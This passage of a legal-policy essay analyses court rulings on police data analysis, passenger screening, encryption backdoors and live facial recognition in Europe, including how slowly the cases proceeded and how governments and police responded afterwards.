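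The laws in Hesse and Hamburg barely limited the data or the methods, so they needed the strictest conditions for using the analysis. They were disproportionate because they let the police use it to prevent serious offences before there was any identifiable danger. A legislature can allow a broad tool if it reserves it for identifiable dangers, but to let the police start earlier it must narrow the tool, with the statute itself setting the main limits on data and methods and expressly excluding self-learning systems. Officials may fill in technical details, but they must publish them, because people rarely learn that the police have analysed their data and so cannot bring the lawsuits that would clarify a vague law.

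The judges said that outside such early use, the police may use self-learning systems only with special procedural safeguards. They did not have to decide what those safeguards should be.

Both states argued that their police did not use everything the laws allowed, and that the technology could not yet do some of it, but the judges assessed what the laws permitted. Hamburg had also replaced the word "analysis" with "interpretation" to exclude self-learning software, but the judges saw no significant difference between the two. Their approach is much stricter than that of the English Court of Appeal, which considered only how South Wales Police had used its cameras so far. It is also better suited to software that gains new functions after a ruling.

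The judges declared Hamburg's provision void. They let Hesse's stay in force until the state passed a new law, or until 30 September 2023 at the latest, because the police relied on it. With immediate effect, however, the police could use it only if specific facts suggested that somebody had already committed a particularly serious offence, and if there were grounds to expect similar offences that would endanger people's lives or the security of the state. They also had to justify each use in writing and leave out data from phone tapping, undercover officers and similarly intrusive sources. The ruling did not affect the power to analyse data to avert a danger, because the complainants had not challenged it adequately.

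The ruling therefore restricted about six in seven uses of hessenDATA from the day of the judgment, but it did not rule against the platform itself. On the same day, Bavaria's interior minister, Joachim Herrmann, promised a legal basis for a new analysis system for the Bavarian police. The announcement, in Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023), describes automated analysis as possible in principle with certain restrictions, which is a fair summary of the ruling.

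### Self-learning software and air passengers

A 2016 EU directive requires airlines to send governments the booking records of everyone who flies into or out of the EU. The records include itineraries, contact details, payment details and baggage information. Before each flight arrives or departs, a national passenger information unit automatically compares them with police databases. It may also check them against criteria meant to identify possible terrorists and serious criminals not yet known to the authorities. Officials who reviewed the matches from 2018 and 2019 found that at least five out of six were wrong.

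Belgium had extended the system to all flights within the EU that touched its territory, and to trains, buses and ships. The human rights organisation Ligue des droits humains challenged the Belgian law, and a Belgian court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the directive itself was valid. The Court of Justice ruled in June 2022, in a judgment named after the organisation.

The directive requires the screening criteria to be "pre-determined", so the judges concluded that a unit may not use self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. They added that it might be impossible to understand why such a system had produced a match. An official could then hardly review the match, and a passenger could not effectively challenge it in court, for example as discriminatory.

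The ruling's effect on a model that has stopped learning is less clear. If engineers train a model on past cases, freeze it and have officials approve the frozen version, the criteria no longer change by themselves, but the matches may be just as hard to explain. Verfassungsblog (2023) calls the exact scope of the prohibition debatable, while the commentary *A Directive altered beyond recognition* reads it as a limit on using self-learning algorithms to develop the criteria in the first place. This broader reading makes more sense, because freezing a program does not help passengers find out why it flagged them.

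The judges also required an official to review every match against clear, objective standards and pass it on only if there is reasonable suspicion. The reviewer's conclusion takes priority over the software's result. The criteria must take account of facts both for and against a passenger. Passengers need not see the criteria while the authorities are handling their case, but they must be able to understand how the criteria and the programs work. If a passenger sues, the court must be able to examine both, and so must the passenger unless state security is under threat.

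The judges upheld the directive by reading limits into it, because EU courts prefer an interpretation that keeps a law valid. Some of those limits made the system smaller. A government may screen all flights within the EU only while it faces a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable. At other times, it must limit screening to particular routes or airports and have grounds for choosing them. It may keep a passenger's data beyond six months, up to a limit of five years, only if it has objective evidence that the passenger poses a risk. It may not use the data for immigration control.

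The judges produced the revised version in this case themselves, and the Belgian court had no power to postpone its effects. But the Swiss court that found Switzerland's bulk interception unlawful in 2025 gave lawmakers five years to repair it. Despite the revision in the EU case, everyone who flies into or out of the EU goes through the automated screening, whether or not anybody suspects them.

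### Encryption and the core of privacy

The messaging app Telegram offers "secret chats" with end-to-end encryption, so only the devices in a conversation hold the keys to read it. The Russian authorities ordered the company to provide the information needed to decrypt the secret chats of six users. Telegram could not do this without building a weakness into software that everybody used. Anton Podchasov, another Telegram user, was among those who challenged the order.

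The Russian law behind the order covered far more than six users. According to LawEuro (2024), it required internet companies to store everyone's messages for six months and data about those messages for a year, and to give the authorities access along with any information needed for decryption. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had overstepped any acceptable margin of appreciation. The court considered the duty to decrypt disproportionate because it threatened the encryption of all users. Verfassungsblog's *No Backdoor for Mass Surveillance* (2024) called the ruling an important message to other European governments considering backdoors, deliberate weaknesses that would let the authorities read encrypted messages.

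Better safeguards might make it lawful to store messages and give the authorities access to them, but they would do little about the weakened encryption. A warrant requirement binds only the police, so a criminal or a foreign agency that finds the weakness can still use it. This makes *Podchasov* the clearest of the four rulings in which the design was the problem. The ruling had little direct effect because Russia had already left the Convention.

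Duroy and Scheinin build a broader theory on the judges' remark that the Russian law impaired the very essence of the right to private life. They distinguish principles, which a court weighs against other interests, from rules, which settle a case as soon as they apply. Most of the right to privacy consists of principles, but in their view its essential core works as a rule, so no security aim can override it. The core is a person's freedom to choose what to share and with whom, if anyone. It covers especially private subjects, such as health and intimate thoughts, and confidential relationships, such as those with a spouse, doctor or lawyer.

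If the police have concrete grounds to suspect someone, surveilling that person may fall outside the core, and a court would then weigh the benefits and harms. Surveilling everyone without suspicion would breach the core, however useful it was.

However, the core of a right should be narrow, and a rule against all suspicionless surveillance looks very broad. Duroy and Scheinin reply that a violation on a massive scale still violates each individual's rights. In the South Wales case, the Court of Appeal also looked at one person at a time, but it reached nearly the opposite conclusion because scanning a single face seemed negligible. The depth of each intrusion therefore matters more than whether a court focuses on the individual, and reading people's messages is a much deeper intrusion than measuring their faces for a second.

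An agency cannot know whether a message is about someone's health, or addressed to their lawyer, until it has examined the message. A rule that protects only such messages therefore takes effect too late, unless it forbids general access altogether. Such a ban would also rule out the bulk interception that the Strasbourg court accepted in *Big Brother Watch*, and Duroy and Scheinin think that judgment can hardly be reconciled with *Podchasov*. They consider the possible distinction that *Podchasov* was about the content of messages and *Big Brother Watch* primarily about data describing them, but reject it because location data alone can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic.

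The Strasbourg court has not adopted this theory. As Duroy and Scheinin acknowledge, it has used the word "essence" inconsistently, sometimes to end the analysis and sometimes only for emphasis. In *Podchasov* it found both that the duty to decrypt was disproportionate and that the law impaired the essence of the right.

### Why these systems failed when others passed

All four courts reviewed a law as a whole, so they could consider everyone whose data the state might process. In the South Wales case, the English judges assessed two deployments by their effect on one man. Some of the difference in outcome may therefore come from the kind of challenge rather than the technology.

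The systems also differed in what they produced. London police use cameras to look for people already on a list, and an officer can check a match by comparing two pictures. SyRI and the passenger criteria flagged people whom nobody had suspected, and the laws in Hesse and Hamburg would have allowed software to do the same. Someone flagged in this way needs to know the basis for it. Bulk interception does not fit this explanation, because the Strasbourg court accepted it in principle even though agencies also use it to find unknown people. The most likely reason is that the court gives governments wide discretion on national security.

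Secrecy alone did not make a system unlawful. GCHQ's search terms were secret, but a commissioner and a tribunal could inspect its records. The authorities may at first withhold the criteria for screening passengers, but once a passenger sues, the court, and normally the passenger, must be able to examine them. In the SyRI case, even the judges did not know how the model worked, and no other independent body had examined it.

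The amount of data also mattered, though it did not decide the cases by itself. Facial recognition, bulk interception and passenger screening all involve large numbers of people. SyRI and hessenDATA could combine an unusual variety of information about one person, from tax records to traffic accidents. The German Federal Constitutional Court considered screening large numbers of people less serious if the software compares the data within seconds and nothing happens to people who do not match. The Court of Appeal reasoned similarly when it called the effect of the South Wales cameras on each passer-by negligible, although it found the trial unlawful on other grounds.

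Each system had a human check. Analysts reviewed SyRI's results, trained officers operated hessenDATA, and the passenger directive already required officials to review each match. In the Dutch and EU cases, the judges asked whether the check could catch a mistake and whether anyone could tell that it had. A government does not answer either question by adding a human reviewer to an unexplained score.

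The practical effects of the rulings also varied. Hamburg lost a power its police had never used, and Russia no longer answered to the court that ruled against it. The Dutch ruling removed the legal basis of a system that the government had used in only about five projects under the SyRI law. The rulings most restricted the police in Hesse, who had to meet the new conditions in thousands of cases a year, and EU governments that had been screening every flight or keeping every passenger's records for five years.

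## How long courts take

South Wales Police first used live facial recognition in May 2017, and the Court of Appeal ruled that use unlawful in August 2020, 39 months later. The case went about as smoothly as such cases can. Edward Bridges had threatened to sue unless the force stopped using the cameras immediately. The force kept using them, but the chief constable promised not to try to prevent the case from being heard (Gregory 2018), and both sides wanted early guidance.

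| Case | First use | Claim | First ruling on legality | Final ruling | Compliance due |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges, South Wales | May 2017 | 2018 | 4 September 2019 | 11 August 2020 | No date set |
| Thompson and Carlo, London | 2016 | 24 May 2024 | 21 April 2026 | Claimants sought to appeal | Nothing to comply with, as the police won |
| Glukhin, Moscow | September 2017 | 31 January 2020 | 4 July 2023 | Same ruling, final on 4 October 2023 | Russia had already left the Convention |
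| Big Brother Watch, UK | Unclear; revealed in 2013 | 4 September 2013 | 13 September 2018 | 25 May 2021 | No date set; Parliament had already replaced the statute |
| Digitale Gesellschaft, Switzerland | Unclear | 2017 | 19 November 2025 | Open to appeal | About November 2030 |

In the London case, Holgate and Farbey ruled on the Metropolitan Police's policy ten years after the force began using the technology and 26 months after officers stopped Shaun Thompson by mistake. The ruling did not cover the rules that had applied to the stop, because Thompson and Silkie Carlo withdrew that part of the claim in a settlement.

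### Where the time goes

People can't challenge a system until they know about it. The UK intercepted communications under a statute from 2000, but the applicants in *Big Brother Watch* complained only after Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013. Cameras in a street are easier to notice, but people can still miss them. Bridges said he saw no signs in the Cardiff shopping street until he was close to the van, and the Court of Appeal thought that many people whose faces the force scanned would not have known about it.

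Going through the national courts before applying to the European Court of Human Rights can take years, but Nikolay Glukhin did it quickly. A Moscow court fined him in September 2019, and another dismissed his appeal five weeks later. The European Court was slower, taking almost 17 months to notify the Russian government of his complaint and two more years to decide it.

In Switzerland, the claimants first had to establish that they were entitled to sue. Only after the Federal Supreme Court ruled that they were did the Federal Administrative Court examine the surveillance itself. Judging by its case number, the dispute returned to that court in 2020, so the examination took about five years.

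A stay, which pauses a case, can delay it for longer than the pause itself. The Metropolitan Police asked for one 11 days after Thompson and Carlo filed their claim, so that it could finish reviewing its policy. The claimants refused, but a judge granted it in July 2024. The pause lasted seven weeks, but at the end of it the force published new rules, and the claimants had to rebuild their case around them. They filed new grounds and applied to use a new expert report in November, and a judge gave them permission to go ahead in April 2025. The parties exchanged more evidence until late that year, and the two-day hearing took place in January 2026. A deployer that kept rewriting its rules could force claimants to keep revising their case. The Metropolitan Police rewrote its rules once, and the judge who granted the stay also allowed the claimants to respond to the new ones.

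Appeals added 11 months in Bridges's case, and without them he would have lost. They added far more in *Big Brother Watch*. A smaller panel of the Strasbourg court had already found in 2018 that the UK's bulk interception violated the Convention, though it accepted the rules on obtaining material from foreign agencies. The applicants then asked the Grand Chamber to take the case. According to the European Court of Human Rights, the Grand Chamber held its hearing in July 2019 and gave judgment 22 months later. By then the case had lasted seven years and eight months. The applicants' request caused this part of the delay, but it also led to the detailed list of safeguards that the Swiss judges later used.

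Even after claimants win, a court may give the authorities time to comply. The Swiss judges allowed five years because lawmakers were already revising the intelligence law and the monitoring was important for gathering intelligence. If the law still falls short after that, the monitoring must end. heise's *Fundamental Rights* reported that the claimants wanted it to stop immediately. If the government uses all five years, the claimants will have waited 13 years from their complaint, and people will have spent the last five under a system that a court has found unlawful.

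The five years the Swiss court allowed are hard to justify when a court has other options. In the Hesse case, the German Federal Constitutional Court gave the state less than eight months to replace its law and restricted the police in the meantime. The Swiss court could perhaps have done something similar, for example by protecting journalists' and lawyers' communications immediately. The Court of Appeal declared South Wales Police's "ongoing" use of the cameras unlawful, but set no deadline and did not specify how that use had to change.

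### What the deployers did in the meantime

In most of these cases, the authorities kept using the technology while the judges were considering the case, and often used it more. South Wales Police carried out its roughly 50 deployments before any court had ruled.

Moscow had live facial recognition on more than 3,000 cameras in September 2017. By September 2020, seven months after Glukhin applied to Strasbourg, all of the city's roughly 175,000 cameras had it, and by 2022 the city had more than 220,000 cameras. A ruling in his favour in 2020 would have concerned a much smaller system, though the Russian government might well have ignored it.

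London's police also expanded their use of the technology. When the High Court allowed Thompson and Carlo's case to proceed, Big Brother Watch said that deployments had increased significantly in recent years. It later said that the police scanned 4.2 million faces in 2025. Mark Rowley's figure was more than three million, though it may cover a different period. By either count, London's police scanned several times as many faces in one year of the lawsuit as South Wales Police had in its whole trial.

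The force also installed fixed cameras in Croydon while the claim was pending. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that more than 470,000 people passed them during a six-month pilot, which led to 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 people. Delay can therefore do harm whether or not the cameras stay on in the meantime. If they were unlawful, the police unlawfully scanned hundreds of thousands of people. But the police might have missed some of the people they arrested if a court had ordered the cameras off and later found them lawful.

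### Why judges rarely stop a system early

That choice arises when a claimant asks for interim relief, a temporary order. In England, the claimant must first show that there is a serious issue to be tried. The judge then asks whether money could later make up for what either side loses in the meantime. If not, the judge compares the likely harm from granting the order with the likely harm from refusing it, including harm to the public.

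Judges are most willing to step in when waiting would destroy what the claimant is trying to protect. In 1990 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, suspended part of an Act of Parliament in the *Factortame* case because Spanish-owned fishing companies might otherwise have suffered losses they could never recover. But the judges said a court should not normally stop an authority from enforcing an apparently valid law unless the challenge to it looks very firmly based.

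People who challenge surveillance tend to do badly on this comparison. The High Court dismissed Bridges's claim on every ground in 2019, so a judge is unlikely to have found it overwhelming a year earlier. Even the appeal judges who ruled in his favour considered the effect on him negligible. The police, by contrast, can warn that they will miss wanted people, and an intelligence agency can warn of an attack. A judge who has seen only part of the evidence will be reluctant to dismiss such a warning.

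The London judges mention no request to halt the cameras in their account of the proceedings. A July 2025 hearing on interim applications dealt with evidence and costs.

Even a successful request may change nothing. In December 2013, Richard Leon, a federal judge in Washington, found that the US National Security Agency's bulk collection of telephone records was probably unconstitutional. He ordered the agency to stop collecting two people's records, but immediately suspended the order during the government's appeal on national security grounds. An appeals court overturned the order in 2015.

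Courts are more likely to grant a narrower interim order. In March 2008, about ten weeks after a German law began requiring telephone companies to store everyone's call data for six months, the German Federal Constitutional Court let the storage continue but restricted the authorities' use of the data to investigations of serious crime. It struck the law down two years later. The interim order had protected people from some of the harm without requiring the court to decide first whether the whole system was justified. A court could have treated facial recognition the same way, for instance by temporarily limiting watchlists to people wanted for serious offences.

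The Strasbourg court can also ask a state to suspend an action while a case is pending, but it generally does so only when someone faces an imminent risk of irreparable harm, typically deportation to a country where they may be tortured. Courts have acted much faster in some disputes with AI companies, so litigation need not be as slow as it was in the surveillance cases.

### What judges gain by waiting

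The best defence of slow courts is that judges know more by the time they rule. If Bridges had brought his case in May 2017, the judges would have had no arrests to consider and no record of false alerts. At the hearing for the High Court's *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD* (2019), they could examine two deployments and a police officer's review of earlier alerts. The London judges had even more evidence, including statistics on how the new policy had worked. Judges who rule early may also imagine a system more dangerous or more useful than the one the police are running.

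However, even when a case takes years, the relevant facts may remain unknown or unused. After almost eight years, the Strasbourg judges still did not know how many internet cables the UK was tapping. The London judges had figures on effectiveness, but nobody asked them to weigh those figures.

Courts can also influence people who are not yet in front of them. Panopticon's *AI and Policing*, a commentary published on a legal blog whose contributors include barristers who acted for the Metropolitan Police, says the force had a big advantage over South Wales Police because it knew from the earlier judgment what had troubled the Court of Appeal. The precedent therefore changed the force's policy before a judge examined it. But the precedent dated from August 2020 and the new policy came into effect in September 2024, so the change took longer than the lawsuit that had produced the precedent.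 For those four years, the force's rules included passages that it later admitted were unclear and might seem more permissive than it intended.

A claim may also change conduct before anyone rules on it. Big Brother Watch says that the Metropolitan Police committed to a thorough review after the legal action began, and that the new policy removed broad watchlist categories covering victims, people at risk of harm and associates of people already on the list. The claim could have influenced what the review changed, since the claimants had set out their objections in detail by then. It cannot have caused the decision to hold a review, which Holgate and Farbey note the force made on 14 March 2024, three weeks after the mistaken stop and ten weeks before the claim. The force may have expected to be sued when it made that decision.

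### How much AI changes in 39 months

Facial recognition has been a fairly easy test of whether slow courts can keep up with technology. According to Panopticon, the London judges had seen no evidence that the technology or the way the police used it had changed significantly since Bridges's case, so they could start from the same legal requirements. The claim about police use is doubtful, because the London watchlists were far longer, but the basic process was the same.

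General-purpose AI changes much faster. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures their progress by time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would double nearly 11 times (39 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 10.8) in the 39 months between the first deployment in South Wales and the appeal ruling, making it about 1,800 times as long. In the 26 months between Thompson's stop and the judgment, it would double about seven times, making it roughly 150 times as long.

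These figures assume a constant rate over several years and come from tests made up largely of software tasks. They don't measure how accurately a model recognises faces or how dangerous it is. Some doublings are also larger steps than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that going from three minutes to half an hour is much easier than going from half an hour to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

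The doubling rate seems fairly robust on METR's data. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, although the horizons were much less certain. With a 10 per cent error, 39 months would still contain about 10 to 12 doublings.

A more serious objection is that tests exaggerate what AI can do in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's results with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on work inside the companies. Naam finds that, at an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, and that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations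 predicted. But even if doubling took twice as long as METR estimates, the horizon would double more than five times in 39 months, making it about 40 times as long. An AI product could easily be several generations old by the time of a final ruling.

The delay would matter little if the ruling applied equally well to newer versions of the system. A requirement to publish the criteria for a watchlist, for example, still applies when the police buy better software. But a finding that a system is accurate enough, or that its effect on people is negligible, might no longer be true after a single update.

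The five cases in the table are too few to show which situation is more common, and the table omits disputes that claimants settled or abandoned. A larger sample would give better evidence if it recorded which version of a system was in use when the claim was filed and when the court ruled, how often claimants sought and won interim relief, and whether deployers accepted that a ruling covered their current version. If deployers usually accepted this, courts could be fast enough at their present pace. If claimants usually had to sue again after an update, courts would have to rule much faster or impose temporary restrictions like the German one more often.

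## What governments and police did after the rulings

Most governments and police forces that lost in court rewrote their rules. In England and Wales, police also later scanned far more faces than before the first ruling.

### South Wales stops and starts again

South Wales Police stopped using live facial recognition after the Court of Appeal ruled against the force in August 2020, and returned to regular use in 2023. The judgment may not fully explain the pause, since the South Wales Evening Post reports that the Covid pandemic was the reason for the gap in 2021. According to Nation.Cymru, a Welsh news site, the force kept paying for the technology during the pause, spending £239,743 in 2021 and £490,381 in 2022, more than in any year since 2018.

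The software's record had improved before the ruling. In the force's first months of use, 2,554 of its 2,727 alerts were wrong. There were 88 wrong alerts in 2018 and 59 in 2019. Nation.Cymru later reported that by August 2025 the force had gone six years and more than 80 deployments without a false alert, so the last one came about a year before the appeal judgment. The pending lawsuit may have made officers more careful, but the judgment cannot explain the improvement.

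The judgment deserves more credit for the testing that followed. After the Court of Appeal's ruling on bias, the National Physical Laboratory tested the software for the South Wales and London forces. At a similarity threshold of 0.6, it found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups. At lower thresholds, the software wrongly matched black people more often than others, so whether it treats people equally depends partly on the threshold the police choose.

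The ruling against South Wales Police also affected neighbouring Gwent Police, which nobody had sued. Gwent's *Standard Operating Procedure for the use of Retrospective Facial Recognition Technology (RFR)* (2025) covers the comparison of a stored picture with a database after the event. Its record of changes shows that the findings of a "PSED Study" were incorporated in May 2023. PSED stands for public sector equality duty, which South Wales Police had breached. The next entry, from August 2025, responds to an audit by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Both Welsh forces had agreed to that audit, according to the ICO's *Executive summary of the South Wales Police and Gwent Police audit report* (2025), so a regulator got the rules changed without a lawsuit.

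Tests have also found bias in software that no court had examined. The Home Office released several test reports in December 2025, though Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* said they were hard to find. At a low threshold, the software police used to search the national database wrongly matched 5.5 per cent of black subjects, 4 per cent of Asian subjects and 0.04 per cent of white subjects. The Home Office says forces can start using a replacement in 2027.

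### London's numbers

Police in England and Wales rarely used live facial recognition until 2023. A consultancy counted 613 deployments by ten forces between 2015 and September 2025, 463 of them in 2024 and 2025 (Jacques, 2025, *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability*). Liberty Investigates counted 63 deployments in 2023 and at least 256 in 2024, when forces scanned nearly 4.7 million faces (*Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars*).

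London accounts for most of the recent deployments. The London Assembly, which scrutinises the mayor, has published figures for the years to 2024. *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025) covers the following year, and POST, Parliament's science and technology office, gives the number of alerts that year. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists each deployment, and the last row of the table gives their total.

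| Period | Deployments | Faces scanned | Alerts | Confirmed false alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to 2024 | 212 | Nearly 2 million | Not given | Not given | 804 |
| September 2024 to September 2025 | 203 | More than 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 962 |
| 6 January to 16 October 2026 | 295 | About 4.65 million | About 2,880 | 17 | About 1,500 |

The first two periods overlap slightly, and published totals do not always agree. For 2025, South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition* gives 3.5 million faces, while Big Brother Watch gives 4.2 million. The trend is still clear. The Metropolitan Police carried out 180 deployments in 2024, or about three and a half a week. In 2026 it averaged six and a half a week before Holgate and Farbey upheld its policy on 21 April, and nearly eight a week afterwards. Most of the growth therefore came while the lawsuit was pending.

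The arrest rate has not fallen noticeably as the force has expanded its use of the cameras. In both of the later periods, it made roughly one arrest for every 3,100 faces scanned. Of the 962 people arrested in the year to September 2025, 549 were wanted by the courts and 347 by the force itself, according to Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge*. More than a quarter of the arrests involved violence against women and girls.

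False alerts are rare, but eight of the ten in that year concerned black people. In BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, the force replied that the sample was very small and that any imbalance was not statistically significant. A simple calculation casts doubt on that conclusion. Even if 40 per cent of the people who walked past were black, about three times their share of London's population, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten only about once in 80 tries. The calculation treats the ten alerts as independent, and it cannot separate a fault in the software from the effect of a watchlist with many black people on it. Readers would need to see the force's own calculation before they could accept its conclusion.

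About 280 of the 295 deployments in the 2026 log were at crime hotspots, the policy category that Thompson and Carlo challenged, and the rest were at events. The force recorded none under the policy's narrowest category, which covers specific intelligence about where a wanted person is likely to be.

Watchlists have kept growing, from 16,843 names at the first deployment in January to 18,561 in mid-October. Police also continued to use lists of identical length after the ruling, which the claimants had taken as a sign of reuse. On 22 September the lists for Tooting in south London and Hammersmith in west London both had 18,461 names. Two lists drawn up separately for different local crimes would rarely have exactly the same number of names, though equal length does not prove that the names were the same.

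### New forces, fixed cameras and immigration

Malcolm Dowden, a privacy specialist at the law firm Pinsent Masons, predicted in Computer Weekly's *UK High Court dismisses facial-recognition judicial review case* that the April judgment would lead to wider use of facial recognition, including at the border. Much of what he predicted has happened, although several of the projects had started before the ruling.

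The Metropolitan Police announced in June that it would put fixed cameras, which it can move as crime patterns change, in Soho and the West End by the end of 2026 and introduce them across London faster from 2027. The Metropolitan Police's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots* cites the court victory and the earlier pilot in Croydon, where officers switched the cameras on for 24 operations and had one false alert. The force also reported that crime in the area fell by 10.5 per cent from the previous year. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how crime changed in similar areas that had no cameras.

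Other forces have started using live facial recognition too. Greater Manchester Police was using watchlists of about 9,000 names by the end of 2025. On one December day in the city centre, it scanned 40,766 faces and made one arrest, and officers took some other action in 12 cases (Greater Manchester Police, *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments*, 2026). Nottinghamshire Police introduced the technology in the summer of 2026 as "just another tool to fight crime". In a joint letter, eight organisations asked it to stop (Collings, *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police*, 2026). The British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces at London stations without a correct alert (Big Brother Watch, *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations*, 2026).

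In April, Holgate and Farbey accepted the London policy's guidance on protests as a safeguard, but did not have to assess its use at a particular march. The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) reports that London's police used the cameras at an anti-immigration march in May. The force's log has one entry for an event that weekend, at King's Cross, with 13,111 faces and three arrests.

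Handheld devices raise a different problem, because an officer can walk up and scan one person's face. Plans for a London trial became public shortly after the government's consultation on a new law closed in February 2026. A critic whose statement appears on the London Assembly website said this made "a mockery of the process". Officers in Wales already have a phone app for identifying people who are unconscious or refuse to give their names. Swansea Bay News' *South Wales and Gwent police roll out facial recognition app* reports ten arrests in South Wales in the app's first few months.

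The largest change of purpose is in immigration. In November 2025 officials tried live facial recognition on passengers at the Welsh port of Holyhead. Over three days and ten sailings they scanned 2,038 people against a list of 1,942 and got no alerts, according to the official record, *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026). In October 2026 Immigration Enforcement, part of the Home Office, published rules that also cover administrative breaches of immigration law, which are not crimes. Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch calls this a difference in kind in The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026). The3million, which represents EU citizens in Britain, fears that errors in immigration records will lead officers to stop people who are in the country lawfully. By November the Home Office was considering using the cameras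 at transport hubs and public events, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026).

No statute mentions Immigration Enforcement's use of live facial recognition. The Home Office's *IE LFR Legal Mandate 2.0* relies on powers it treats as implicit in the Immigration Act 1971. It also lists the supporting paperwork, including a policy, operating procedures, an equality assessment and signs for the public. The policy covers who can be on a watchlist, who authorises a deployment and how a person checks each alert. These are largely the subjects on which the Court of Appeal had found South Wales Police's documents inadequate.

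### The law that police are waiting for

The government has accepted that existing law is inadequate. When it opened its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* in December 2025, the Home Office said that the patchwork of rules did not give police the confidence to use facial recognition "at significantly greater scale". It promised to respond within 12 weeks, which would have been early May if counted from the closing date. The response came on 4 November, after the plans for the West End and the immigration rules.

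The response proposes a statute for police and other public bodies in England and Wales that use biometric and similar technologies for law enforcement. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the statute would also cover some safeguarding work and that the government intends to include it in its Police Reform Bill. A legally binding code of practice would set the standards for police, and shops and other businesses would have a separate code. One new independent body would take over the work of the existing overseers and monitor compliance.

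The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) describes two further safeguards clearly linked to Bridges's case. An independent tester would have to check any technology for bias by age, sex or race. Police could use facial recognition only when they believe wanted people could be in the area. The Court of Appeal had noted in 2020 that no rule required police to have reasonable grounds to expect anyone on the watchlist to be there.

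The second safeguard may restrict very little. With more than 18,000 names on a list, an officer could honestly believe that one of those people could be on almost any busy street in London. Requiring specific reasons to expect particular people would be much stricter, and judging by the Metropolitan Police's log, few of the force's current deployments would meet that test.

The new body could not switch a system off by itself, but in extreme cases it could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules. If the body could inspect the police's records first, this would improve on lawsuits by passers-by, because it could bring a judge evidence that a campaigner would struggle to obtain.

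William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supports the plan but has listed much that it leaves open. The government has not decided which safeguards will be in the Act and which in the code, which ministers could presumably change more easily. It has not set out how officers should measure necessity and proportionality, or who will enforce the rules for businesses. Webster also expects facial recognition to spread to drones and officers' body-worn cameras, so he wants Parliament to be able to add technologies later. Digital rights groups sent the Home Office their own list of minimum protections in June, according to Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026).

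Meanwhile, the Home Office has paid £11 million to triple the number of facial recognition vans. Ryder had wanted the law to come first.

### Interception law after Strasbourg

Parliament passed the UK's main reform of bulk interception, the Investigatory Powers Act, in November 2016, while *Big Brother Watch* was still pending before the Strasbourg court. Under the Act, a minister still decides whether to issue a bulk interception warrant, but a Judicial Commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, must approve it before it takes effect. This "double lock" addresses the court's later objection that, under the previous system, nobody outside the government had to approve a warrant.

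The commissioner reviews the minister's conclusions on necessity and proportionality under the principles of judicial review rather than making the decision afresh. The warrant must also specify the operational purposes for which analysts may examine what they collect. These purposes give the commissioner more information than the old certificates did, but they are not the same as the categories of selectors that the Strasbourg judges wanted.

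The lawsuit may have encouraged the reform, but other events may have too. Snowden's leaks had caused a public controversy, and in 2015 David Anderson, the government's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, had recommended that judges approve warrants.

The 2021 ruling's effect on journalists is easier to trace. In 2023 the government amended the Act by remedial order, a procedure for correcting legislation that conflicts with the Convention. Analysts now need independent approval before searching bulk intercepts for journalists' confidential material or sources.

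A second Act, in 2024, mostly made surveillance easier. It created lighter rules for large datasets in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy. It also let agencies make wider use of internet connection records to discover new suspects, and let ministers require some companies to notify them before making service changes that could hinder access. Within about a year, the UK had strengthened the checks on one power and extended others.

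Switzerland has until about November 2030 to comply with its court's judgment. The government had already consulted on revising the intelligence law in 2022, with a draft that proposed new powers against violent extremism and changes to supervision. Even a good reform would therefore not be enough to show that the judgment caused it.

### Germany, the Netherlands and Russia

Hesse replaced its law on police data analysis in the summer of 2023, before the German Federal Constitutional Court's deadline, and kept its analysis system, hessenDATA. Hamburg had no working system to keep. Hesse's new provision specifies in much more detail when the police may run an analysis and which data they may use. Campaigners have challenged the new provision too.

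Other German states treated the ruling as guidance on how to acquire such a system. Bavaria passed a law for its own Palantir-based platform in 2024, and Baden-Württemberg followed in 2025. Both legislatures could draw on the court's account of what a valid law must contain. But Bavaria had been preparing its platform before the judgment, so the ruling more clearly affected the terms of the purchase than the decision to buy.

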